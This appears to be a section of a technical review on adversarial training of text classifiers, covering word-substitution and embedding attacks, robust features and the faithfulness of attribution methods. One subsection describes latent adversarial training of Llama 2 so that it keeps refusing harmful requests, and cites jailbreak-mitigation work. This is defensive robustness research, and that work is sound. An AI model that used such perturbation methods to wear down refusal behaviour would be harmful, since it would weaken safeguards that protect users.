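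Gupta and colleagues' noise bursts could serve the same purpose as the digits in BlockMNIST, where adversarial training stopped gradients from highlighting irrelevant parts of an image. Researchers could train a standard and a robust network to detect the bursts, then measure, without removing any sound, what share of each network's attribution falls inside the burst. The robust network might not do much better, since the standard network's map already marked the burst clearly in the published example. A harder test could hide the burst in a noisy street recording or require the network to distinguish between two similar bursts.

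## What does adversarial training change in a text model?

Developers train text models adversarially in two main ways. The attacker either replaces words with near-synonyms or shifts the words' embeddings. Training on replaced words is the more direct way to make a model resist altered text. But most of what researchers know about the features inside adversarially trained text models comes from models trained with shifted embeddings or hidden layers, so the evidence on robustness mostly comes from different models than the evidence on features.

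### Replacing words

Suppose a classifier correctly labels the review "I highly recommend it" as positive. A word-substitution attack starts from a list of permitted replacements for each word, such as "commend", "urge" and "advocate" for "recommend". It ranks the words by how much each affects the prediction, then tries replacements for the most important word first. Automatic checks reject replacements that seem to change the meaning or break the grammar. The attack moves down the ranking until the classifier mislabels the review or no permitted changes are left. The developer then trains the model on the altered review with its original label, "positive".

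The search has to take shortcuts because a text has too many possible versions to check them all. If each of m words has n possible replacements, there are (n + 1)ᵐ versions, as Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) point out in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*. A 20-word review with five replacements per word has about 3.7 quadrillion versions.

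People rarely write the lists by hand. Some attacks take synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database. Others use a language model to fill in a blank where the word was, or take the word's nearest neighbours in a set of embeddings. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (2020), for example, permits any word within a distance of 0.5. It first adjusts the embeddings with an existing method that pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart, because ordinary embeddings often place antonyms close together.

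### Shifting embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) avoided the search in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. They joined the embeddings of all the words in a text into one long vector s and moved it in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

$$r=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2},\qquad g=\nabla_s L(\theta,s,y)$$

This takes one step, like the attack on the panda photograph, but it limits the ℓ₂ length of the change and keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's entries.

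In a simplified example, a review consists of one word, "good", whose two-dimensional embedding is (1.0, 0.5). If the gradient of the loss is (−3, 4), its length is 5. With ε = 0.1, the attack moves the embedding by 0.1 × (−3, 4)/5 = (−0.06, 0.08), to (0.94, 0.58).

| Word | Position | Distance from "good" | Distance from the shifted point |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1.0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.10 |
| great | (1.3, 0.9) | 0.50 | 0.48 |
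| bad | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The shifted point, (0.94, 0.58), does not correspond to any word, so nobody could type a review that gives the model this input. The closest word is still "good".

Miyato and colleagues rescaled the embeddings so that each dimension had a variance of 1, because otherwise the model could make the attack negligible by enlarging every embedding. They used 256 dimensions for film reviews from IMDB, so a typical embedding has a length of about 16. Limiting the attack to a change of length 5 across the whole review's embeddings worked well. Spread evenly over a review of average length (239 words), a change of that size moves each word's embedding by only about 0.3.

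Miyato and colleagues used the method to make the classifier more accurate on ordinary text. They did not offer it as a defence, since the shifted embeddings match no words and an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer. The classifier's error rate on IMDB reviews fell from 7.39% to 6.21%, but only to 7.20% when they shifted the embeddings in random directions.

### Shifts that people can read

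A researcher might still want to know what the attack "changed" in a review. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) made this possible in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* by building each shift from directions that lead to real words:

$$r=\sum_k \alpha_k d_k$$

Here dₖ is a vector of length 1 that points from the current word to word k, and αₖ is its weight. The experiments used only the ten nearest neighbours of each word. The attack chooses the weights that raise the loss most, within a limit on their overall size. The word with the largest weight can then be read as a replacement for the current word.

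In the two-dimensional example, the direction from "good" to "great" is (0.6, 0.8) and the direction to "bad" is (−1, 0). The loss rises at a rate of 1.4 towards "great" and 3 towards "bad". Scaling these rates to a total length of 0.1 gives weights of 0.04 and 0.09, so a person would read the shift as "good" turning into "bad". The unrestricted shift also points partly towards "bad", but only because there are few other directions in two dimensions. In 256 dimensions, an unrestricted shift usually points towards no particular word.

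When Sato and colleagues looked for the best-matching word anyway, the unrestricted attack turned "practise" into the misspelling "UNFORTUNETELY". With the restriction, the attack moved "better" towards "worse" in a positive review. In a task of finding grammatical errors, it moved "practise" towards "play", the right correction.

These readings are sensible, but the restricted attack can only point to nearby words, so it would produce readable shifts for any model. Both models in the comparison were adversarially trained, and the examples come from two sentences. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether adversarial training itself makes a text model's gradients more meaningful. A more informative test would compare the replacements that the same restricted attack picks for a standard model and an adversarially trained one.

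The readable shifts are still useful for finding faults. In one negative review, Sato and colleagues followed the largest shift and changed "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie". The classifier then labeled the review positive, although its meaning was essentially the same.

The restriction didn't make the classifiers less accurate overall, which surprised the researchers. On short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, the error rate was 14.24% with restricted shifts and 15.84% with unrestricted ones. On DBpedia, a set of Wikipedia pages sorted by topic, restricted shifts did slightly worse, at 0.99% compared with 0.92%. The restricted attack also had a larger numerical limit, so restricting the directions may not account for the whole difference.

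Barham and Feizi (2019) extended the idea in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*. They project each shift onto the direction of a nearby word and drop shifts below a threshold, so only a few words in a text change.

### What would a robust feature be in text?

Ilyas and colleagues call a useful feature robust if it still predicts the label after the worst allowed change. In text, the substitution list defines the allowed changes, so whoever writes the list decides which features count as robust.

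Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) give the example of film reviews in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*. Professional critics may use more jargon than other reviewers and also write harsher reviews, so jargon helps predict a negative label. But an attacker can add jargon to a positive review by replacing plain words with technical ones. Jargon is therefore a useful but non-robust feature. Unlike most such features in photographs, it is one that people can understand.

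A robust feature can also be a bad one. The sentiment classifier described at the start of the report relied on the word "Blu-ray". If the substitution list has no replacement for "Blu-ray", no substitution attack can remove it, and adversarial training does not penalize the model for using it.

The synonym lists are often poor, as Chiang and Lee (2022) found in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and WordNet gives "commend" as a synonym for that sense. But the attacks pool the synonyms of every sense, so they also allow "urge" and "advocate". In 4,140 successful attacks on a classifier of news topics, only 20.2% of the 26,600 replacements matched the sense of the original word, and 75.4% were synonyms of some other sense.

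Candidate lists generated from embeddings or a language model did worse. The table shows what Chiang and Lee found in an average list of 30 candidates.

| Source of the list | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, wrong sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT fills a blank | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
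| BERT sees the original word | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

These figures probably overstate the problem a little, because WordNet distinguishes many fine shades of meaning, a program predicted which one applied, and the database lacks some acceptable replacements. The attacks also filter their candidate replacements, though Chiang and Lee found that the filters miss many bad ones.

Zhao and colleagues consider a word swap fair if a person would give the altered text the same label, even if its meaning changes. Replacing "recommend" with "urge" distorts a sentence about trade policy but doesn't change its topic. In a film review, the same swap could remove the only sign that the writer liked the film. Training a sentiment classifier with a list of swaps that works for sorting news by topic may therefore make it ignore the words that show the writer's opinion.

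Even a careful list of allowed swaps can make a feature treat too many words alike. Suppose two words can be swapped only if they are within 0.5 of each other. If "warm" is 0.4 from both "hot" and "mild", but "hot" and "mild" are more than 0.5 apart, then "warm" can be swapped with either word, but "hot" can't be swapped with "mild". A feature that no single allowed swap can change in any text must still treat all three words alike.

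*Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) builds features that stay the same when synonyms are swapped. It does this without adversarial training, by encoding synonyms before they reach the network. If a group of synonyms shares one code, swapping words within the group doesn't change the network's input, and people can interpret the resulting feature by looking at the group. Its readability depends entirely on whether the words in the group have similar meanings.

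In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) looked for robust features without using a list. They inserted a narrow layer between BERT, a language model, and the classifier that uses its output. They trained the layer to keep information about the label and discard other information about the text. On IMDB reviews, accuracy under TextFooler, a common substitution attack, rose from 0.8% to 52.2%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at 91.5%.

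They describe this as filtering out non-robust features, which doesn't quite fit the definition. A non-robust feature like jargon predicts the label, so a layer that keeps information about the label should tend to keep that feature. The penalty may instead remove many weak clues at once, because storing each one increases the penalty and adds little information about the label. That would resemble the linear classifiers that drop weak inputs under attack, but the experiment doesn't test this.

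### Which form makes a model resist altered text?

To compare the approaches, Altinisik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on film reviews in several ways and attacked each version with four word-substitution methods. The table gives their IMDB results, averaged over the attacks, with a range where they tested more than one variant.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Successful attacks (%) | Training time (minutes) |
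|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5 | 63.8 | 79 |
| Word substitution, three variants | 92.6–92.7 | 49.2–59.5 | 1,494–1,601 |
| Shifted embeddings, two variants | 93.2–93.8 | 66.2–71.4 | 158–163 |
| Back-translation | 93.4 | 41.6 | 211 |

Training on replaced words made the attacks succeed less often and lowered accuracy by about one point. Training on shifted embeddings didn't help against these attacks, although one variant was the most accurate on clean reviews. The best defence on this dataset was back-translation, a non-adversarial method that adds copies of the reviews that a program has translated into another language and back. On a second dataset of shorter reviews, back-translation did about as well as training on replaced words.

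The finding about embeddings doesn't hold in every study. When Zhang and colleagues trained BERT with PGD on embeddings as a comparison, its accuracy on IMDB under the TextFooler attack rose from 0.8% to 35.7%. Altinisik and colleagues found that TextFooler's success rate rose from 80.6% to 94.7% after such training. Their training attack may have been too weak, since it used three steps and limited the shifts to an ℓ₂ length of 0.003. The two studies may also have let TextFooler change different numbers of words.

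### Neighbouring words and specialised neurons

Miyato and colleagues looked at which words ended up near each other. In the standard model, "bad" was the third-closest word to "good". The model had first learned to predict text, where the two words appear in similar places. After adversarial training on IMDB reviews, "bad" was only the 19th-closest, and "good" fell from fourth to 36th among the neighbours of "bad". Training on random shifts moved "bad" only from third to sixth among the neighbours of "good".

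This probably happens because the classifier's score has to change between "good" and "bad". If the two words are close together, the score has to change steeply, so a small shift can change it a lot. Moving them apart allows a gentler slope, which helps even when the attack can't reach "bad". If both embeddings have typical lengths, "good" and "bad" started about 13.6 apart, while the attacker could shift the whole review by at most 5.

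The new neighbourhoods better match the words' meanings in a review. However, Miyato and colleagues examined only a few strongly positive or negative words, in a model trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. The same training might push apart two words that people consider similar if they predict different labels.

To examine individual neurons, Altinisik and colleagues trained BERT to label each word's grammatical category, once in the ordinary way and twice with shifted embeddings. For each category, they selected the five neurons most closely associated with it, collected the words that most activated those neurons, and counted how many belonged to the category. The table compares ordinary training with the PGD version.

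| Category | Ordinary training | PGD on embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 2 of 15 | 6 of 10 |
| Comparative adjective | 3 of 9 | 7 of 13 |
| Modal verb | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Past-tense verb | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Colon or semicolon | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Present-tense verb, third person singular | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Adverb | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Verb ending in -ing | 10 of 12 | 15 of 15 |

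Over all eight categories, the share of matching words rises from 46% to 66%. It is 53% for the other embedding method, which trains the model to give similar outputs for shifted and unshifted text. Altinisik and colleagues conclude that adversarial training produces more focused neurons. We would expect this if adversarial training reduced superposition, but they didn't measure superposition.

The counts are small, and two categories got worse. The drop for past-tense verbs may be misleading. After PGD training, the words that most activated these neurons were "expire", "face", "become", "exist" and "disagree", all verbs in their basic form. The neurons still seem to respond to something specific, and might indicate the past tense by staying inactive. A second test gave a weaker result. A simple classifier using only the ten highest-ranked neurons scored 34.2% after ordinary training, 35.3%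 after PGD training and 38.6% after the other method.

They didn't analyse any model trained on replaced words. The more focused neurons therefore appeared after the kind of training that did not protect BERT from altered text in their own sentiment tests. Robustness to changes that a reader would recognise may not be what made the neurons more focused.

### How Llama 2 represents refusal

In a large language model, the attacker can also shift the representation at a hidden layer. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) gives the reason for trying this. Hidden layers represent high-level concepts more abstractly than the input does, so training there may change the model more lasting ways than training on altered inputs. If f computes the representation x reaches at the chosen layer and g does the rest of the calculation, the goal of latent adversarial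 training is:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

This is Mądry and colleagues' objective with the change δ moved inside the network. Developers mostly use it to make models keep refusing harmful requests. Some versions also penalise the model for giving an unwanted answer a high probability. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) does this, with shifts applied at the embeddings and three hidden layers. The results can depend on where the shifts are applied. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), shifting only the last token at the last layer was ineffective, while shifting several tokens at an earlier layer worked much better.

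In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied how such training affects a model's representation of refusal. They compared the original 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with a copy trained on shifted embeddings and a copy trained on shifts at the fourth layer. They gave each model 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and calculated the difference in activations within each pair.

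Singular value decomposition then finds the directions along which these differences are largest. For the three differences (5, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3), the squared lengths add up to 50. The first direction accounts for 41 of that, or 82%, and the second for 18%. The corresponding shares in Llama 2 were:

| Model | First direction | Second direction | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 54.2% |
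| Shifted embeddings | 43.8% | 4.8% | 48.6% |
| Shifted hidden layer | about 54% | about 20% | about 74% |

Training on the hidden layer concentrated refusal in two directions, although Abbas and colleagues had expected the shifts to spread it over more. Most of the change is in the second direction. Training on embeddings left the structure mostly unchanged, so the layer that the attacker shifts seems to matter more here than adversarial training itself. By contrast, Elimadi found that attacks on embeddings made GPT-2's representations more concentrated, though Elimadi measured their overall variation rather than the difference between two kinds of request.

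A more concentrated representation is simpler to describe but not necessarily easier to understand. Abbas and colleagues say they are unsure what the directions mean. In plots of the activations, harmful and harmless requests became harder to tell apart after hidden-layer training, whereas we would expect a cleaner concept of harm to make them easier to tell apart.

The wording of the training data might be part of the cause. Labunets (2026) reports in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* that a small language model represents refusal in few directions when the refusals in its training data have repetitive openings, while more varied openings can spread it across more directions. If the two adversarially trained copies of Llama 2 learned from the same refusals, the data alone can't explain why only one of them changed. But hidden-layer training may have strengthened a pattern that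 the data already created. Repeating the comparison with varied refusals would help separate the two influences.

The choice of requests also limits what the two directions can represent. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, including refusals of unsafe requests, of tasks the model can't do and of unclear questions. Each set had its own direction, and analysis with a sparse autoencoder showed that the categories shared a core of features but also had features of their own. Abbas and colleagues took their harmful instructions from a single collection, so their result may describe how training reorganised only one kind of refusal.

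## Are explanations of adversarially trained text models more faithful?

Several studies suggest that explanations of adversarially trained text models are more faithful, but most of the evidence comes from removing words and measuring how much the model's output changes. Adversarial training can affect how much the output changes even if the explanations are no better. A 2023 experiment that included random words for comparison provides the most convincing result, though the gains it found depend on the attribution method.

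### Removing words from two models

Suppose model A gives a film review a 0.95 probability of being positive, and model B gives it 0.80. An attribution method ranks the words for each model, and an experimenter removes each model's three highest-ranked words. The probability falls by 0.35 to 0.60 for A and by 0.25 to 0.55 for B, so A's explanation has the higher comprehensiveness.

But A may simply react more strongly to any missing words. To check, the experimenter could remove three random words instead. The results might look like this:

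| Model | Full review | Top-ranked words removed | Random words removed | Extra drop for top-ranked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

Now B's explanation looks better, because its ranking adds more to the drop than A's does. This comparison is still imperfect, because if a model relies a little on nearly every word, even a flawless ranking will do only slightly better than chance.

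The problem mostly disappears when researchers compare two attribution methods on one model, since the model reacts to damaged text in the same way both times. But to find out what adversarial training does, they have to compare two models, which may react to damaged text differently.

### Higher scores after training on replaced words

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) claims that adversarial training makes text models more interpretable. Its method, A2T, replaces words with near-synonyms. It uses the gradient to decide which words to replace first, so it doesn't have to run the model once for every word. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, while TextFooler took 17,268.

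The researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with an improved training procedure. Before each pass through the data, they attacked about a fifth of the training texts, then trained on the original and altered texts together. On IMDB movie reviews, this cut the success rate of the TextFooler attack against BERT from 85.0% to 66.0%.

To measure faithfulness, they ranked the words in 1,000 test texts per dataset with LIME. They removed the top word, then the top two, and so on up to ten, and combined the drops in confidence:

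$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(f(x_i)-f\big(x_i^{(k)}\big)\Big)$$

Here f is the model's confidence in the correct label, xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is text i without its k top-ranked words, N is the number of texts and K is 10. The table gives the scores, apparently in percentage points. In the third row, the replacement words came from a language model.

| Model and training | Rotten Tomatoes | IMDB | Yelp |
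|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 33.43 | 7.78 | 12.78 |
| BERT, A2T | 34.25 | 10.74 | 13.18 |
| BERT, A2T with a language model | 32.17 | 9.12 | 11.14 |
| BERT, back-translation | 0.39 | 6.02 | 11.10 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 0.01 | 0.35 | −1.09 |
| RoBERTa, A2T | 0.45 | 0.43 | −1.01 |

A2T raised the score in all six comparisons, but only the gain for BERT on IMDB is sizeable. Yoo and Qi trained each model three times but didn't report how much the scores varied, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. Taking the replacement words from a language model lowered BERT's score on two of the three datasets.

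Yoo and Qi suggest that RoBERTa's low scores might mean it is less interpretable than BERT, but that makes its score of 0.01 on Rotten Tomatoes hard to explain. Those reviews are short, so removing ten words takes away much of the text, and RoBERTa classified 87.5% of the full reviews correctly. Either LIME failed to find the words RoBERTa relied on, or RoBERTa stays confident when given only fragments.

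BERT's score on the same dataset fell from 33.43 to 0.39 after training with back-translated reviews, while its accuracy hardly changed (85.40% and 85.65%). Unless the 0.39 figure is an error, the score can fall sharply for reasons that have little to do with how well the model classifies reviews.

### Confident answers to damaged text

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) argue in *Robust Infidelity* that faithfulness scores based on iterative masking shouldn't be used to compare the interpretability of different models. They propose calling the property these scores measure "sensitivity to iterative masking" instead of faithfulness.

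Crothers and colleagues give the example of the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words", from a positive film review. Integrated gradients ranked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest. They removed the words in order of rank, first by replacing each with a marker for an unknown word, then by deleting it. The table shows the classifier's confidence, in percent, that the text is positive.

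| Words removed | Replaced by a marker | Deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| 1 | 97.6 | 98.6 |
| 2 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| 3 | 71.7 | 88.0 |
| 4 | 86.0 | 94.2 |
| 5 | 94.8 | 94.6 |

Removing three words lowers the classifier's confidence by 27 points with the marker and 11 with deletion. Removing five lowers it by only about 4 points with either method, because confidence recovers as more words are removed. When only the word "words" is left, the classifier labels it positive with almost 95% confidence. The score therefore depends on how the experimenter removes words and when the removal stops, even though the model and the explanation stay the same.

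Crothers and colleagues used a measure they call fidelity for their main comparison. They masked words, starting with the highest-ranked, until the model's answer changed, then subtracted the average share of masked tokens from 1. For example, a 20-token text contributes 1 − 5/20 = 0.75 if the answer changes after five tokens are masked. A text contributes 0 if the answer never changes, even when the ranking is good.

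BERT and RoBERTa detected toxic Wikipedia comments about equally well, with F1 scores (which penalise both missed cases and false alarms) of 90.3 and 90.7. Fidelity was 30.4% for BERT and 11.8% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's answer never changed as words were removed on 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT. Keeping the answer "harmless" lowers the fidelity score, but it is usually correct, because about 91% of the comments in this dataset are harmless and removing words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic.

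Crothers and colleagues also checked how far masking moves a text from the training data. In short film reviews, masking two words produced representations far from those of ordinary reviews. Longer texts change less with each masked word, but more words must be masked before the model's answer changes. For BERT on the Wikipedia comments, this took an average of about 70% of the tokens.

Masking a word can also act as an adversarial attack. In a headline about a recall vote in Venezuela, replacing "vote" with "election" changed BERT's answer from world news to business news, and so did masking "vote". A person would probably still classify the masked headline as world news. A model scores better on the removal test if its answer changes here, but adversarial training is supposed to prevent such changes.

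### Thirty-two adversarially trained models

Crothers and colleagues tested the effect of adversarial training directly by retraining BERT and RoBERTa on four datasets against four attacks, which replaced words or changed individual characters. Half of each training set consisted of attacked texts from an existing collection, so the attacks didn't adapt to the model during training.

The table gives fidelity on unaltered texts, in percent. The last column gives the range over the four attacks.

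| Model | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Film reviews | 49.1 | 45.4–49.9 |
| BERT | Wikipedia comments | 30.4 | 41.2–64.3 |
| BERT | Civil Comments | 10.3 | 32.1–80.5 |
| BERT | Climate tweets | 67.8 | 65.8–69.4 |
| RoBERTa | Film reviews | 45.5 | 42.0–49.2 |
| RoBERTa | Wikipedia comments | 11.8 | 28.0–61.3 |
| RoBERTa | Civil Comments | 5.0 | 60.3–86.9 |
| RoBERTa | Climate tweets | 72.2 | 68.8–72.4 |

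They conclude that adversarial training has no consistent effect on fidelity. On film reviews and climate tweets, every score changed by less than 4 points. With only about 200 texts for each model and dataset, such differences could well be due to chance. But all 16 models for detecting toxic comments scored higher, many by a wide margin.

The results were more erratic on attacked texts. For BERT on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, training against TextFooler raised fidelity from 34.1% to 80.7%. Training the same model against DeepWordBug, which misspells words, lowered fidelity from 18.8% to 8.9%.

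The large gains on toxic comments don't necessarily mean better explanations. If most comments are harmless, a higher score largely means that the model switches to "toxic" more readily when words are missing. The attacked training texts may have included many toxic comments disguised to look harmless, which could teach a model to treat any odd-looking text as toxic. Masking words at random would help test this, because if the model has learned to do so, the scores should rise for random rankings too.

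Given this objection, Yoo and Qi's suggestion that RoBERTa is less interpretable is unsupported, because it depends on comparing how two models react to damaged text. Their result for BERT on IMDB is harder to judge. Removing LIME's top words lowered BERT's confidence more after A2T training, but without a comparison with removing random words, this isn't good evidence that the words were better chosen.

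### Do the rankings beat random words?

Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, include that comparison. Their method, REGEX, fine-tunes BERT with two additions. The first makes the model more robust by penalising large gradients and the quantity

$$\max_{\delta}\;\ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)$$

where δ is a small shift of the embeddings and ℓ measures how much the model's output changes. This is called virtual adversarial training. It resembles ordinary adversarial training on embeddings, but it compares the output with the model's own answer to the unshifted text instead of the correct label.

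The second addition uses explanations during training. It ranks the words by their integrated gradients attributions and masks the lowest-ranked ones. It then trains the model's attention (the weights it uses to combine information from different words) to match the attributions for both the full and the masked text.

On reviews of Amazon pantry products, REGEX raised the sufficiency of integrated-gradients explanations from 0.27 to 0.52 (scaled here so that higher is better). Sufficiency rose slightly more for randomly chosen words, from 0.25 to 0.55, so the gain doesn't show that the explanations improved. The model had become better at classifying reviews from a few words of any kind, possibly because it was trained on masked texts.

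The table subtracts the score for random words from each attribution method's score. Comprehensiveness is more informative here because the scores for random words changed less. DeepLift, the second method, compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input.

| Reviews | Integrated gradients, ordinary | Integrated gradients, REGEX | DeepLift, ordinary | DeepLift, REGEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
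| Film (SST) | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Film (IMDB) | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Yelp | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| Digital music | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Pantry products | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.37 |
| Musical instruments | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

DeepLift's advantage over random words grew on all six datasets, and by a large amount on five. Integrated gradients improved clearly on the first three datasets but little or not at all on the Amazon reviews. Of the favourable results, these hold up best against the objection of Crothers and colleagues, though subtracting the random score can't remove every difference in how two models react to missing words.

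DeepLift's rankings were hardly better than chance for the ordinary models, so it may have been a poor method for them. A smoother model is easier to describe with a simple approximation. REGEX may therefore have made DeepLift more accurate without greatly changing which words the model relies on.

Most of the gain seems to come from the robustness training. On SST, DeepLift's comprehensiveness was 0.25 for the ordinary model, 0.17 with explanation-guided training alone, 0.44 with robustness training alone and 0.52 with both. Li and colleagues don't give random scores for the versions with only one kind of training, so those results can't be corrected in the same way.

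Their other test trains a new classifier on only the highest-ranked words from each text, much like keep and retrain for images, so the classifier never has to handle unfamiliar damaged text. With DeepLift, rankings from REGEX raised the new classifier's F1 on all six datasets, by 0.4 to 3.5 points. With integrated gradients, they raised it on two datasets and lowered it on four.

This second test makes DeepLift's gain more credible. However, it has the same weakness as retraining tests for images, because the original model may not have relied on the selected words.

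### The same answer for different reasons

Swapping a few words in a text can greatly change the attribution that explains a model's answer, even if the answer stays the same. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that searches for such swaps. It masks one word at a time to find those that most influence the attribution. Starting with the most influential, it then replaces each one with the permitted word that changes the attribution most without changing the answer.

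In one news story, the attack replaced "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton", "location" with "places" and "Romania" with "Rumania". The classifier's confidence that the story was world news fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, but the correlation between the words' attribution scores before and after the attack was −0.07, close to the zero expected of unrelated scores. *DARE* (2023) develops and tests two methods for training biomedical text classifiers to have more stable attributions.

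Consistency and faithfulness are separate properties for text, as they are for images, though Ivankay and colleagues count such instability as a failure of faithfulness. If the model relied on different words to reach the same answer, a faithful explanation has to change.

Inconsistent explanations can still reveal a weakness in a model. *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* (Chen and Ji, 2022) describes a classifier that labels a review positive because of the word "clever". After someone replaces "clever" with a synonym, the prediction is still positive, but now because of the neutral word "cinema". Such a model got the right answer by luck and may fail under other attacks.

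Ordinary adversarial training doesn't rule this out, because it only rewards the correct answer. Chen and Ji's method, FLAT, also learns an importance φ between 0 and 1 for every word in the vocabulary and adds a penalty:

$$L_{\text{pred}}+\gamma\sum_{i:\,x_i\neq x_i'}\big|\phi(x_i)-\phi(x_i')\big|$$

The first term is the usual loss on original and attacked texts, plus a term that encourages the model to rely on a few important words. The sum covers the replaced words, where xᵢ is the original word and xᵢ′ is its replacement. If "fantastic" has an importance of 0.9 and its replacement "marvellous" has 0.2, the pair adds 0.7γ to the loss, so training pushes the two values together. The trained model multiplies each word's embedding by the word's importance.

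Chen and Ji ranked the words in each text with integrated gradients. They measured the consistency of two texts' rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table gives their results for BERT under TextFooler.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | FLAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
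| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| News topics (AG) | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Question types (TREC) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

On news topics, adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 11.8% to 30.7% but made its explanations less consistent. Chen and Ji ran 32 such comparisons across four architectures, four datasets and two attacks. Adversarial training increased consistency in 14, reduced it in 12 and left it unchanged in six.

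Whether adversarial training raises or lowers consistency seems to depend on the architecture. For the two older networks, an LSTM and a convolutional network, consistency rose in ten cases and fell in three. For the transformers BERT and DeBERTa, it rose in four and fell in nine. Each result comes from a single training run, so many of the small differences may not be reliable.

FLAT gave more consistent explanations than either alternative in all 32 comparisons. This is partly because FLAT trains the model to give a word and its replacement similar importance, which integrated gradients reflect. The model does use these importance weights, so the gain in consistency is real, but Chen and Ji didn't test whether the explanations had become more faithful.

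REGEX also made explanations more consistent between copies of a model trained from different random starting points. Li and colleagues trained four copies and compared the top-ranked quarter of words for each pair. The overlap, as a share of all the words in either copy's top quarter, averaged 0.36 for ordinary training and 0.49 for REGEX. This test doesn't remove any words, but if two copies reach their answers in different ways, faithful explanations of them should also differ.

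### When an attack changes the answer

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, use adversarial examples to test attribution methods. They argue that if a small change to a text changes the model's answer, the basis for that answer must have changed, so a faithful explanation should change too. They measure the change in the explanation as (1 − τ)/2, where τ is a version of Kendall's tau that can handle texts with different words. The result is 0 for identical rankings, 0.5 for unrelated ones and 1 for reversed ones.

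They attacked BERT and its smaller version, DistilBERT, in three ways: replacing words, changing characters, and swapping names, places or numbers. The figures below are for BERT on film reviews with replaced words.

| Attribution method | Comprehensiveness | Adversarial sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Gradient | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Gradient times input | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.53 |

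The gradient beats gradient times input on the removal test but does far worse on adversarial sensitivity. Manna and Sett present adversarial sensitivity as a necessary but not sufficient test of faithfulness. A random ranking would score about 0.5 on it and look better than the gradient.

High scores may also have a simpler cause than a change in what the model relies on. In a task with two classes, evidence for "positive" is evidence against "negative". If each text's explanation is computed for its own predicted class, a change in the prediction can reverse the ranking of words even when each word affects the model much as before. A gradient score that measures only the size of a word's effect can't reverse in this way. Reversals in two-class tasks would fit LIME's lower scores on news topics, where there are four classes.

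The test also conflicts with Chen and Ji's approach. They counted similar explanations as better even though their attacks changed many of the ordinary models' answers, but they compared the attributions for each class separately. Researchers could avoid the conflict by expecting similar explanations only where the answer stays the same.

Manna and Sett didn't test adversarially trained models, and their method would be hard to use for comparing such models with standard ones. An adversarially trained model withstands more attacks, so the method would test the two on different texts. For a fairer comparison, researchers could add a meaningless code word to most positive training reviews, confirm that both models depend on it, and check how often each model's explanation ranks the word first.

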